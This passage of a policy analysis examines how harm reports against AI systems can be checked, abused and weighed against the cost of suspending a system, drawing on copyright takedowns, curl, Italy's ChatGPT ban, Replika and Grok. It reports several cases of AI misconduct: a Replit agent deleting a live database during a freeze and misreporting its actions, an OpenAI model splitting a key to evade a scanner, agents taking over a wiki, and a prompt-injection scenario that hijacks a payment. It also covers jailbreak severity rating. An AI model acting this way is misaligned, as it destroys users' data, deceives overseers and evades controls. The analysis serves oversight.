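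The result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but with about 527 tweets per account and nearly 10,000 accounts, even a small drop would be statistically significant. More seriously, people are more likely to receive a notice when they are posting a lot. Notices will therefore tend to arrive near the peak of a burst of activity, and posting would fall afterwards even if nobody were afraid. The pandemic may also have changed people's habits if the counting continued into March 2020. A comparison group of similar accounts without notices would help with both problems, and Matias and colleagues announced a follow-up study with one when they published their preliminary results in 2020.

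Penney's 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*, offers a broader explanation. He argues that people under threat fall silent out of fear of a penalty and also conform to what they think others expect of them. The book is mainly theory and draws on earlier research, so it has no new sample that could settle how large the effect of a notice is.

The three studies have different weaknesses but all suggest a chilling effect, so the effect is likely, though its size is uncertain. None of them covered companies, which have lawyers and budgets and may respond quite differently from a person with a blog.

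### People who hear about someone else's notice

There is less evidence about bystanders, and it comes mainly from one question in Penney's survey. The question asked people to imagine that a friend had posted about a notice, and 76% said they would be more careful about what they said. In reality, hardly anyone posts about notices. When Penney visited 1,000 accounts, he found only 15 bloggers and 13 Twitter users who had posted anything about copyright notices or copyright law.

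Most takedowns are therefore visible only to the person who receives the notice. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that this is one reason people underestimate the abuse. This low visibility probably also limits how many bystanders change their behavior.

Suspending a popular AI model would be far more visible than a copyright takedown. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, hundreds of millions of people could notice, and every other developer could read about the order. If the chilling effect on bystanders is real, it should be larger for AI than for copyright, even if regulators suspend only a few systems.

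### Services that remove too much

Hosts gain little by checking claims, so DigitalOcean's threat to take down all of Página 66 over one article made sense for the company, though not for the site's readers. Masson's *Weaponizing DMCA's* describes a similar case, in which backdated claims about a few posts led to the removal of a cryptocurrency critic's entire blog.

Large services can be just as rigid. On 13 October 2008, three weeks before the US presidential election, John McCain's campaign wrote to YouTube to complain that copyright claims were bringing down its videos. According to Seltzer, the lawyer who founded Lumen, the campaign asked for a full legal review of notices, at least those against candidates' accounts. YouTube insisted on the usual wait of 10 to 14 business days before restoring videos. A video that went down on the day of the letter could have stayed offline until the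 last week of the campaign.

This effect needs a different remedy from the other two. Telling bloggers their rights may make them more willing to object, but it doesn't change what a host stands to lose by leaving a blog up. Fraud can also have the opposite effect, because a company that discovers many of the reports it receives are lies may start to ignore true ones, which is the risk Holland saw with forged court orders.

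### What might be chilled if anyone could have an AI system suspended

An AI system, unlike a newspaper article, lets a fraudster cause the harm and then report it. Suppose a rival of the company behind the bookkeeper's assistant sends one of that company's customers an invoice with hidden instructions, waits for the assistant to pay the wrong account, and complains. The payment is real and the logs confirm it, so checking only whether it happened will support the complaint. Radsch told Waugh of reports of a similar tactic in copyright, in which American police officers play popular songs during arrests so that copyright filters will block bystanders' videos. The AI version is conjecture, but Khan's experiments suggest that it wouldn't be difficult, since hidden text triggered a fault in agents every time.

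Reliance by customers has the most evidence from 2026. The order against Fable 5 led to Legion LegalTech's lawsuit, doubts in Europe about American AI, and advice to keep a second model ready. None of this shows how many customers used less AI as a result, and a company that splits its work between two suppliers may use as much as before.

Security research certainly suffered while defenders were without Mythos 5, and Fable 5's new classifier interferes with some harmless debugging. Both would have happened even if nobody had been afraid. Researchers may now report fewer jailbreaks, but that is conjecture. A company in Amazon's position has some reason to hesitate to report, since it sells the model that its report could take offline. A competitor of the developer would have the opposite incentive and might report trivial flaws as serious ones.

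**Disclosure by developers** could fall or rise under the threat of suspension. The Washington lawyer who asked why developers would keep volunteering for government tests was describing a possible chill, but Kessler's warning to companies that stay out suggests that the same threat may make them cooperate. Anthropic promised more openness to get its models back, but that is weak evidence of what other companies will do when nobody is pressing them. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach isn't clear evidence of a chill either, because fear of bad publicity would explain it just as well.

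Researchers could test some of this with the method Matias and colleagues used. They could count the flaws reported to Anthropic before and after 12 June 2026 and compare the numbers with reports to other developers. The comparison would be imperfect, since the order may also have frightened people who study other companies' models. Researchers would also need to separate reports about Fable 5 from the rest, because nobody outside Anthropic could test a model that was offline.

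The chilling effect on releases is the most speculative. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own safety concerns, so that decision isn't evidence that fear of takedowns discourages releases. The closest example is Edwin Rijgersberg, who deleted his Dutch model GEITje under pressure from a copyright foundation. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Fable 5 running until the government's order arrived. If developers start to hold back models for fear of reports, hobbyists and small laboratories will probably do so long before the largest companies.

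## Checking a harm report before acting on it

Google's reviewers could not always tell a real news article from a backdated copy. A developer that receives a harm report about its AI system can usually do better, since it can often try out what the report describes. But some of the features that made copyright takedown easy to abuse carry over to AI:

| What made takedown easy to abuse | Does it hold for reports against AI systems? |
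|---|---|
| A notice costs almost nothing to send | Yes for a bare complaint, but a report that others can reproduce takes skill |
| Senders can hide behind false names | Often, since a name on a form proves little |
| Software produces notices in bulk | Increasingly, because AI can write a convincing report in seconds |
| Services gain little by checking | Less so, because a developer loses money when it stops a harmless product |
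| Liars almost never pay a penalty | Probably, since a company can do little more than block the sender's account |

Copyright owners complain about billions of web addresses, so a service can spend only moments on each. Far fewer AI systems are widely used, and a company like Anthropic can spend two weeks testing a single report, as it did with Amazon's. But Página 66 couldn't afford even to send a counter-notice, and a hobbyist who publishes a model is in much the same position.

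Harm reports about AI systems are also easier to test than copyright claims. Anyone with access to a model can give it the prompt in a report and see what it does, but no experiment can show who wrote an article first. However, mistakenly suspending an AI system does much more damage than mistakenly taking down an article. That justifies spending more on the check, but it also makes a false report more valuable. A fraudster who can charge $3,000 to bury a news story could ask an AI company's rival for far more.

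### Who reports, and what they might gain

Users mostly want a fault fixed or their money back, and few have a reason to invent a fault. But they see only the result and may misread it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched users' public posts for cases of AI models deceiving people, warns that transcripts can be fake and that descriptions of what happened are hard to verify. It scored each post for credibility, chose the lower score when in doubt, and excluded anything below 5 out of 9. It compares such reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. No single Yellow Card is fully reliable, but many together can expose a dangerous drug. In the same way, a hundred similar complaints about an AI assistant would be much better evidence than one, provided they came from unconnected customers.

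Competitors gain whenever a product goes offline. Security researchers gain credit and sometimes money, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, but they also tend to supply the best evidence. A company's own monitoring staff gain little from a false alarm and may lose something by reporting real harm. Employees who bypass their managers risk their jobs, although some OpenAI employees told Reuters about the wiki that the company's agents had taken over.

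Many harms never produce a report. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI caused it, keeps a record and passes that record on. Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims are likely to reach one. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, even if it affects more people. The number of complaints about a system is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

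### Companies that have to report themselves

Developers also have legal reasons to report on their own models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code of practice sets out what signatories must do after a serious incident. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
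|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| When the clock starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved, or probably was | When the developer discovers the incident |
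| Follow-up | At least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police |

Under the EU code, a developer's initial report needs little proof. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the developer's response and what the developer doesn't yet know. The root cause analysis can come later. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have less reason to wait until their lawyers are sure.

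SB 53 covers much less. A "critical safety incident" has to involve one of these:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

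An agent that breaks into a Medicare portal and reads some files would probably not count. OpenAI's internal model that split a login key into pieces to get it past a scanner comes closer, but the company could argue that this did not raise the risk of catastrophe.

The law also covers few companies. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be covered in January 2026. The number has probably grown since.

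Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same California office. The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. This saves staff time if the public sends many baseless reports. But the office could also leave a victim's accurate report unread while it reviews the accused company's account. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027.

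### What makes a report credible

The best evidence is a reproduction that also shows what the harm depends on. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents and compare each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 as reported and 76 after corrections, usually to a number, a date or the name of the model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

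Most of the reports were therefore broadly right, but they had already passed through journalists, companies or security researchers. Raw complaints in a company's inbox would almost certainly be less accurate. The corrections also matter more for a suspension than for a database, because a report with the wrong model name could lead a regulator to stop the wrong model.

Wang and colleagues then rebuilt some of the incidents offline. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a period when the customer had forbidden changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues built one version of the project with a shared database and an otherwise identical control with a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions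 with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

The 108 replications cost an average of $3.28 each, and 89% of them reproduced the reported harm. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the alleged cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

A control of this kind also helps decide what to stop. In the Replit case, the customer could have prevented the deletion by keeping the live database out of the agent's reach, without suspending the model. In 62 of 72 incidents that did real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent was doing its job but missed an ordinary hazard. Removing the hazard would often be a narrower remedy than withdrawing the agent. But other agents might soon meet the same hazard, so a company that leaves the agent running has to warn its other customers quickly.

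Reproducing a harm shows that a cause can produce it, but not that it did so in the reported case. Failing to reproduce the harm proves even less. If a fault affects one session in a hundred, 30 test runs will miss it about three times out of four. Wang and colleagues calculate that when 15 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be about 20%.

Logs help to show what happened. In the case of the bookkeeper whose office assistant paid £6,000 to a stranger, they would show what the assistant read before it paid and whether a colleague had approved the payment. The assistant's own explanation is no substitute for them. Replit's agent misreported what it had done, so Wang and colleagues judged harm from the state of the database rather than from what the agent wrote.

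Many true reports don't contain enough detail to test. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. An engineer who tests the wrong version may find nothing and reject a true report.

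A longer form would collect more detail, but every extra question puts some people off. The forms that Longpre and colleagues studied had between 7 and 53 fields. Their own form has six required questions and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests asking reporters to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The bookkeeper could then mark the payment as known and the hidden instruction as estimated.

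A checker also needs to know whether the harm depends on this particular system. If many other models would do the same thing, stopping one protects hardly anyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent US government process for this. CAISI and the NSA would receive each reported jailbreak, reproduce it along with variants, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The government would then match its response to the rating.

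### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help people hack, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up real experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
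| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total score sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

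Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. Anthropic's other main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero, and a zero on that criterion ends the scoring.

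Anthropic's scale therefore includes the defence the company used in June. If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that much weaker models could find the same flaws, Amazon's jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it gives a lot of power to whoever compares the models. The rule against lowering a total does not help if the developer has already decided that the capability gain is zero.

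Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues more broadly that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility, and that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, should run it. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project and so has an interest in the outcome. The project's founders also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

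Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale rates a technique without accounting for where people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, the older scale for ordinary software flaws, has the same weakness, and the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. CNAS's proposed rating comes closer to addressing this because it depends partly on whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long task that an agent carries out by itself.

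Neither scale would help with the bookkeeper's report, which involves a hijacked payment and no jailbreak by the user. Most harm reports will probably describe kinds of harm that have no severity scale yet.

### When most reports are wrong

Even a good check can mislead people if few of the reports it examines are true. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 20 of which (2%) are true and serious, and its check passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then passes 18 true and serious reports and 98 others, so a report that passes has only a 15.5% chance of being true and serious.

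A second check with the same accuracy, applied to the 116 reports that passed the first, leaves about 16 true reports and 10 false ones. A report that passes both checks therefore has a 62% chance of being true.

If someone then sends the company 9,000 more false reports, the same 20 true reports make up only 0.2% of the total.

| | 1,000 reports | 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| True and serious | 20 | 20 |
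| True reports that pass one check | 18 | 18 |
| Other reports that pass one check | 98 | 998 |
| Chance that a report is right after one check | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| Chance that a report is right after two checks | 62% | 14% |

The calculation is easier with odds. The check passes 90% of true reports and 10% of others, so each pass multiplies the odds that a report is right by nine. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 9 to 49 after one pass, and reach 81 to 49 after two. The flood of false reports lowers the starting odds to 1 to 499. This makes true reports harder to believe, so the flooder doesn't need anyone to believe a false one.

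A second check raises the odds this much only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If one employee looks at the bookkeeper's bank statement and another looks at the assistant's payment log, both will confirm that the payment happened, but neither will learn whether a rival planted the invoice. Tracing who sent the invoice would be a much more useful second check.

Each extra check takes time and rejects some true reports. One check misses 2 of the 20 true reports, and two miss about 4. If a single stricter check still passed 90% of true reports but only 1% of false ones, a report that passed would have a 65% chance of being true. That is a higher chance than two ordinary checks give, and the stricter check would miss fewer true reports.

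Cost matters most when a company receives a flood of reports. The company could run quick checks on every report and try to reproduce only those that pass. Wang and colleagues spent $3.28 on each replication. At that rate, testing the 1,016 reports left after one check in the flooded case would cost about $3,300. The real cost would be higher, since they worked from well-documented incidents and most complaints are vague.

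### What happened when AI began writing reports for curl

The software project curl has faced a similar flood. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers, and a small team handles reports of security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). With the check in the example above, a fall from one in six to one in 25 would cut the chance that a passing report is right from 64% to 27%.

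Stenberg called many of the new reports AI slop. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl and included demonstration code and debugger output. It looked credible and took up a lot of his time, but the function it blamed didn't exist and the debugger output was fake. Evidence attached to a report is therefore worth little until someone else reproduces it.

The curl project tried several ways to discourage bad reports. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports nobody admitted it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The project had also been paying $500 to $10,000 for each real flaw, and it stopped at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that payment gave people too strong a reason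 to make up problems "in bad faith".

Within months the junk reports had almost disappeared. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15% to 16% of reports were again real, even though nearly all now showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the payments may have helped, but Stenberg found the same trend when he polled people from dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Better AI tools and more careful users probably explain much of the improvement.

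Good reports then became a problem too. Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Many also overstated how serious the flaw was. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg's team confirmed 5 as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. In May, Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl. The team accepted one, which it rated minor. People who check AI harm reports should likewise expect claims that describe real events but exaggerate the danger.

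*Scrutinize our assessments* (daniel.haxx.se) explains that since 26 October the project has handled minor and medium flaws in public, where outsiders can help and can dispute its ratings, and has kept only severe flaws private. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below the severe level, so most of the work can now be public, though this gives attackers slightly more time to use the minor flaws. An AI developer could do the same with ordinary malfunctions, but not with a working jailbreak that anyone could copy.

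Before that, curl had taken the blunter measure of refusing all security reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. When people worried about an emergency, Stenberg replied that the team would read about it in August. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server take over a user's computer. The report included everything needed to reproduce the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived on 2 July, it would have waited a month.

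### Controls on the people who report

Requiring a deposit with each report would make it expensive to send false reports in bulk. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if it proved real. curl's developers also discussed a deposit on their mailing list. Someone who sent 9,000 false reports would lose $90,000, but a fraudster with one $3,000 job would hardly notice $10. A deposit would also put off people like the bookkeeper, who has already lost £6,000 and might reasonably resent paying to report it.

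Another suggestion on the list was to accept reports only from people with a good record. HackerOne, the reporting service curl uses, gives its users reputation scores but has no setting that would let curl require a minimum score. Such a rule would block most throwaway accounts, but it would also block first-time reporters who have found something serious. Stenberg writes that most reports to curl come from people the project has never heard of.

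The EU's Digital Services Act instead prioritises reports of illegal content on online platforms by who sends them. Under Article 22, a national regulator can give trusted flagger status to organisations that have shown expertise, independence from the platforms, and accuracy. Platforms must deal with these organisations' notices first, though anyone else can still send one. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform tells the regulator, which can investigate and must suspend the organisation's status during the investigation.

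For everyone else, Article 23 requires a platform to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices someone sent, what share of their total these were, and whether they meant to abuse the system. These criteria protect a careless user who makes a few mistakes. Like curl's bans, the suspension does little to stop someone who can return under another name.

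A similar system for AI could give priority to reports from government testing bodies and established security researchers, while still considering reports from strangers. It would need more care over reporters' independence. Amazon, for example, has the expertise to be a trusted reporter on Claude, but it has a large stake in Anthropic and also develops competing models.

Giving a report priority should also not mean assuming it is true. CNAS quotes the administration describing the source of the Fable 5 report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon, the source, probably deserved that description, but the dispute was over how much the jailbreak exposed, and a reporter's good record doesn't establish that.

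## Weighing the cost of stopping against the cost of waiting

A report from a trusted source can pass every check and still be wrong, so whoever decides on a suspension has to weigh its cost against the harm it might prevent. Researchers know more about the cost, mainly because OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023, on the order of the Italian data protection authority. People in the rest of the EU kept using it, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

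### What Italy lost without ChatGPT

Studies of Italy's ban mostly use difference-in-differences. If French programmers' output fell by 2% during the ban and Italians' output fell by 8%, researchers attribute the six-point difference to the ban. This assumes that output in the two countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which they finished before the ban ended. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Developers who belonged to an organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on any given day, and the ban cut that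 by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no clear fall, and developers without an organisation seemed to carry on as before.

A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced developers (those with newer accounts) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced developers closed fewer issues, the bug reports and small requests that make up much of routine maintenance, though this effect was only weakly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices had been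 losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise as wrong, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted novices.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Losing access to ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4%, and novices lost the most. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages, and when access returned, they spent more time reviewing and discussing each other's work.

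The different time spans may explain part of the disagreement. A beginner could manage alone for four days, or even do better, and still miss the help over a month. The two teams also measured different things. Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes, so a beginner who used ChatGPT to produce a lot of mediocre code would count as productive. For a suspension that lasts weeks, the estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is more useful. A 6.4% loss over four weeks is a little more than one working day per developer. That average includes everyone on GitHub, even people who had never opened ChatGPT, so people who relied on it must have lost more.

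Many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, according to the 2023 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky. Such evasion makes a ban both less disruptive and less useful. Programmers who got around the block lost little work, but they kept sending OpenAI the personal data that the authority wanted to protect.

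Investors' reaction looks much more serious. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian listed companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of Italian companies in the industries where ChatGPT could do most, such as information and professional services, fell about 9% behind during Italy's ban on the chatbot and had not recovered two months after it ended. The Italian stock market overall barely reacted.

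A month without a chatbot can't plausibly destroy 9% of a company's value, particularly when its staff could use a competing one. Bertomeu and colleagues think investors may have been worried about what regulators would do next. If so, most of the 9% reflects fear of future bans, which is a real cost of suspending a system but is separate from lost work. Their later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), provides more direct evidence of lost work. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

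All of these findings are about 2023 systems. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's ban began, and people still remembered how they had worked without it. Other chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant also stayed available. Switching off an agent that does whole jobs independently would probably cause far greater losses, and the Italian data doesn't help estimate what a hospital would lose if its system were suspended.

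### What Replika's users lost

Lost output is also the wrong measure of the cost of stopping some systems. Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, so chatbots that had flirted with them the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

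In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and compared those from before and after the order.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 | 63 |
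| Posts that mention a refund | 3 | 321 |

Users showed no similar anger in the same weeks of 2022, so the change to Replika very likely caused it. The effect of the change on mental health is harder to judge. The researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 were about losing the companion altogether. People who post on a Replika forum are also more attached to the product than most users. Still, moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

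The feature had been hurting people too. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, describes uninvited sexual advances and roleplay that continued after users said they were minors. Leaving the feature unchanged would have been hard to defend. But the order covered only people in Italy and focused mainly on children, while Luka took the feature away from adults in every country. Luka could have removed it in Italy first and given everyone else a week or two of warning, although children elsewhere would have kept access during that time.

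Some users of companion apps respond to restrictions by switching to another app. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people who were unhappy with tighter filters often asked for or recommended apps with looser ones. Restricting one company's product may therefore move some of the harm to other products without reducing it.

### What waiting cost in the Grok case

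In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that ordinary photos posted online were enough, so the victims, some of them children, did not have to be Grok users. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

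AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok on X for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is roughly 160,000 a day. She may have picked an unusually busy day, and some of the images were probably lawful or made with the subject's consent. But even if only one in ten was abusive, each day of delay added about 16,000 abusive images.

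X first restricted the tool on 9 January, fifteen days after the AI Forensics sample began, by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that critics called this insulting and ineffective. They had a point, since anyone willing to pay could continue. But the limit did have some effect, as a news report carried by LexisNexis described a clear drop in explicit images from the days before.

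On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still open the editing tool on X and on Grok's own website and app, and that someone with a free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis. PBS reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok and the Philippines was preparing to. People in the countries that blocked it lost the whole chatbot, including features unrelated to images.

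Regulators that followed their usual procedures took far longer. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can decide that the company broke the law. It opened its investigation into X on 12 January, and later confirmed in a published reply to a Freedom of Information request that it had not yet issued X with any notice of a breach. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation. The European Commission's investigation does not appear to have produced a final decision either. When an EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect in early December 2026, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed new rules or just had to enforce the ones it had.

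The Grok case was easier than most because anyone could open X and see the images, so nobody needed an investigation to confirm the reports. X could also have switched off photo editing while it worked on a filter and left Grok's other functions running. Lawyers might need a year to decide whether X broke the law, but whether the tool should run in the meantime is a separate question.

### How judges weigh the two mistakes

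American judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction. In 1985 a maker of surgical staplers cut off its main American distributor, which sued and obtained an injunction to keep its contract alive. The maker, already close to bankruptcy, appealed. Upholding the injunction, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should choose whichever course makes mistakes least costly. He expressed this as a formula. Grant the injunction only if

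P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- **P** is the chance that the person asking for the injunction will win at trial, so it is also the chance that refusing would be a mistake.
- **Hp** is the irreparable harm that this person (the plaintiff) will suffer if the judge refuses.
- **1 − P** is the chance that the plaintiff will lose, which would make granting the injunction a mistake.
- **Hd** is the irreparable harm that the injunction will do to the defendant.

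Under Judge Posner's formula for preliminary injunctions, a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction only if denying it would harm the plaintiff more than one and a half times as much as granting it would harm the defendant. Posner adds harm to other people from denying the injunction to the plaintiff's side, and harm to them from granting it to the defendant's.

The formula counts the defendant's losses only when the injunction was wrong. That makes sense for a company that has been breaking a contract, because it had no right to the profits it loses by stopping. It makes much less sense for an AI system with many users. If a developer withdraws a model reported to be faulty, a translator who depends on it loses a day's work whether or not the report was right, and the translator did nothing wrong.

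Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first, and a report that the system overlooks some heart attacks is 90% likely to be right. Switching the system off would prevent harm worth 50 a day if the report is right, but would do harm worth 60 a day whether or not it is right, because nurses sort patients more slowly by hand. Under Posner's formula, the hospital should switch it off because 0.9 × 50 = 45 is greater than 0.1 × 60 = 6. The hospital would do better to keep the system running and have a doctor look at every patient with chest pain.

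### A rule for suspending AI systems

A better rule for AI systems counts the lost service in full and allows for the fact that a stop seldom prevents all of the harm. Stop the system if

p × r × h > b

- **p** is the chance that the report is right, which comes from the checks on it.
- **r** is the share of the harm that a stop would avert.
- **h** is the harm the system does each day if the report is right.
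- **b** is the benefit that people lose each day the system is off.

The left side is the harm that a day's stop is expected to prevent. Harm and benefit have to be in the same units, such as thousands of pounds.

The company that makes the bookkeeper's office assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that hidden instructions in an invoice caused the assistant to pay £6,000 to a stranger. If so, thieves could be taking £100,000 a day from the company's customers. Withdrawing the assistant would prevent only half of that, because the thieves would turn to customers of other assistants, and it would cost customers £5,000 a day in lost work. The expected theft prevented is 0.2 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £10,000 a day, so withdrawal has an expected net benefit of £5,000 a day.

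The company could instead switch off only the payment feature. Suppose this prevents 80% as much harm as withdrawing the whole assistant, and costs customers £1,000 a day because they have to pay their bills by hand. Switching off the feature then has a greater net benefit than withdrawing the assistant, even though it prevents less harm.

Both measures do worse if customers switch to another assistant with the same fault. In that case, r might fall to 0.1 for the full stop.

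| Measure | r | Expected harm averted a day | Benefit lost a day | Gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the assistant | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Switch off payments only | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Withdraw the assistant, but customers find the same fault elsewhere | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Switch off payments only, but customers find the same fault elsewhere | 0.08 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

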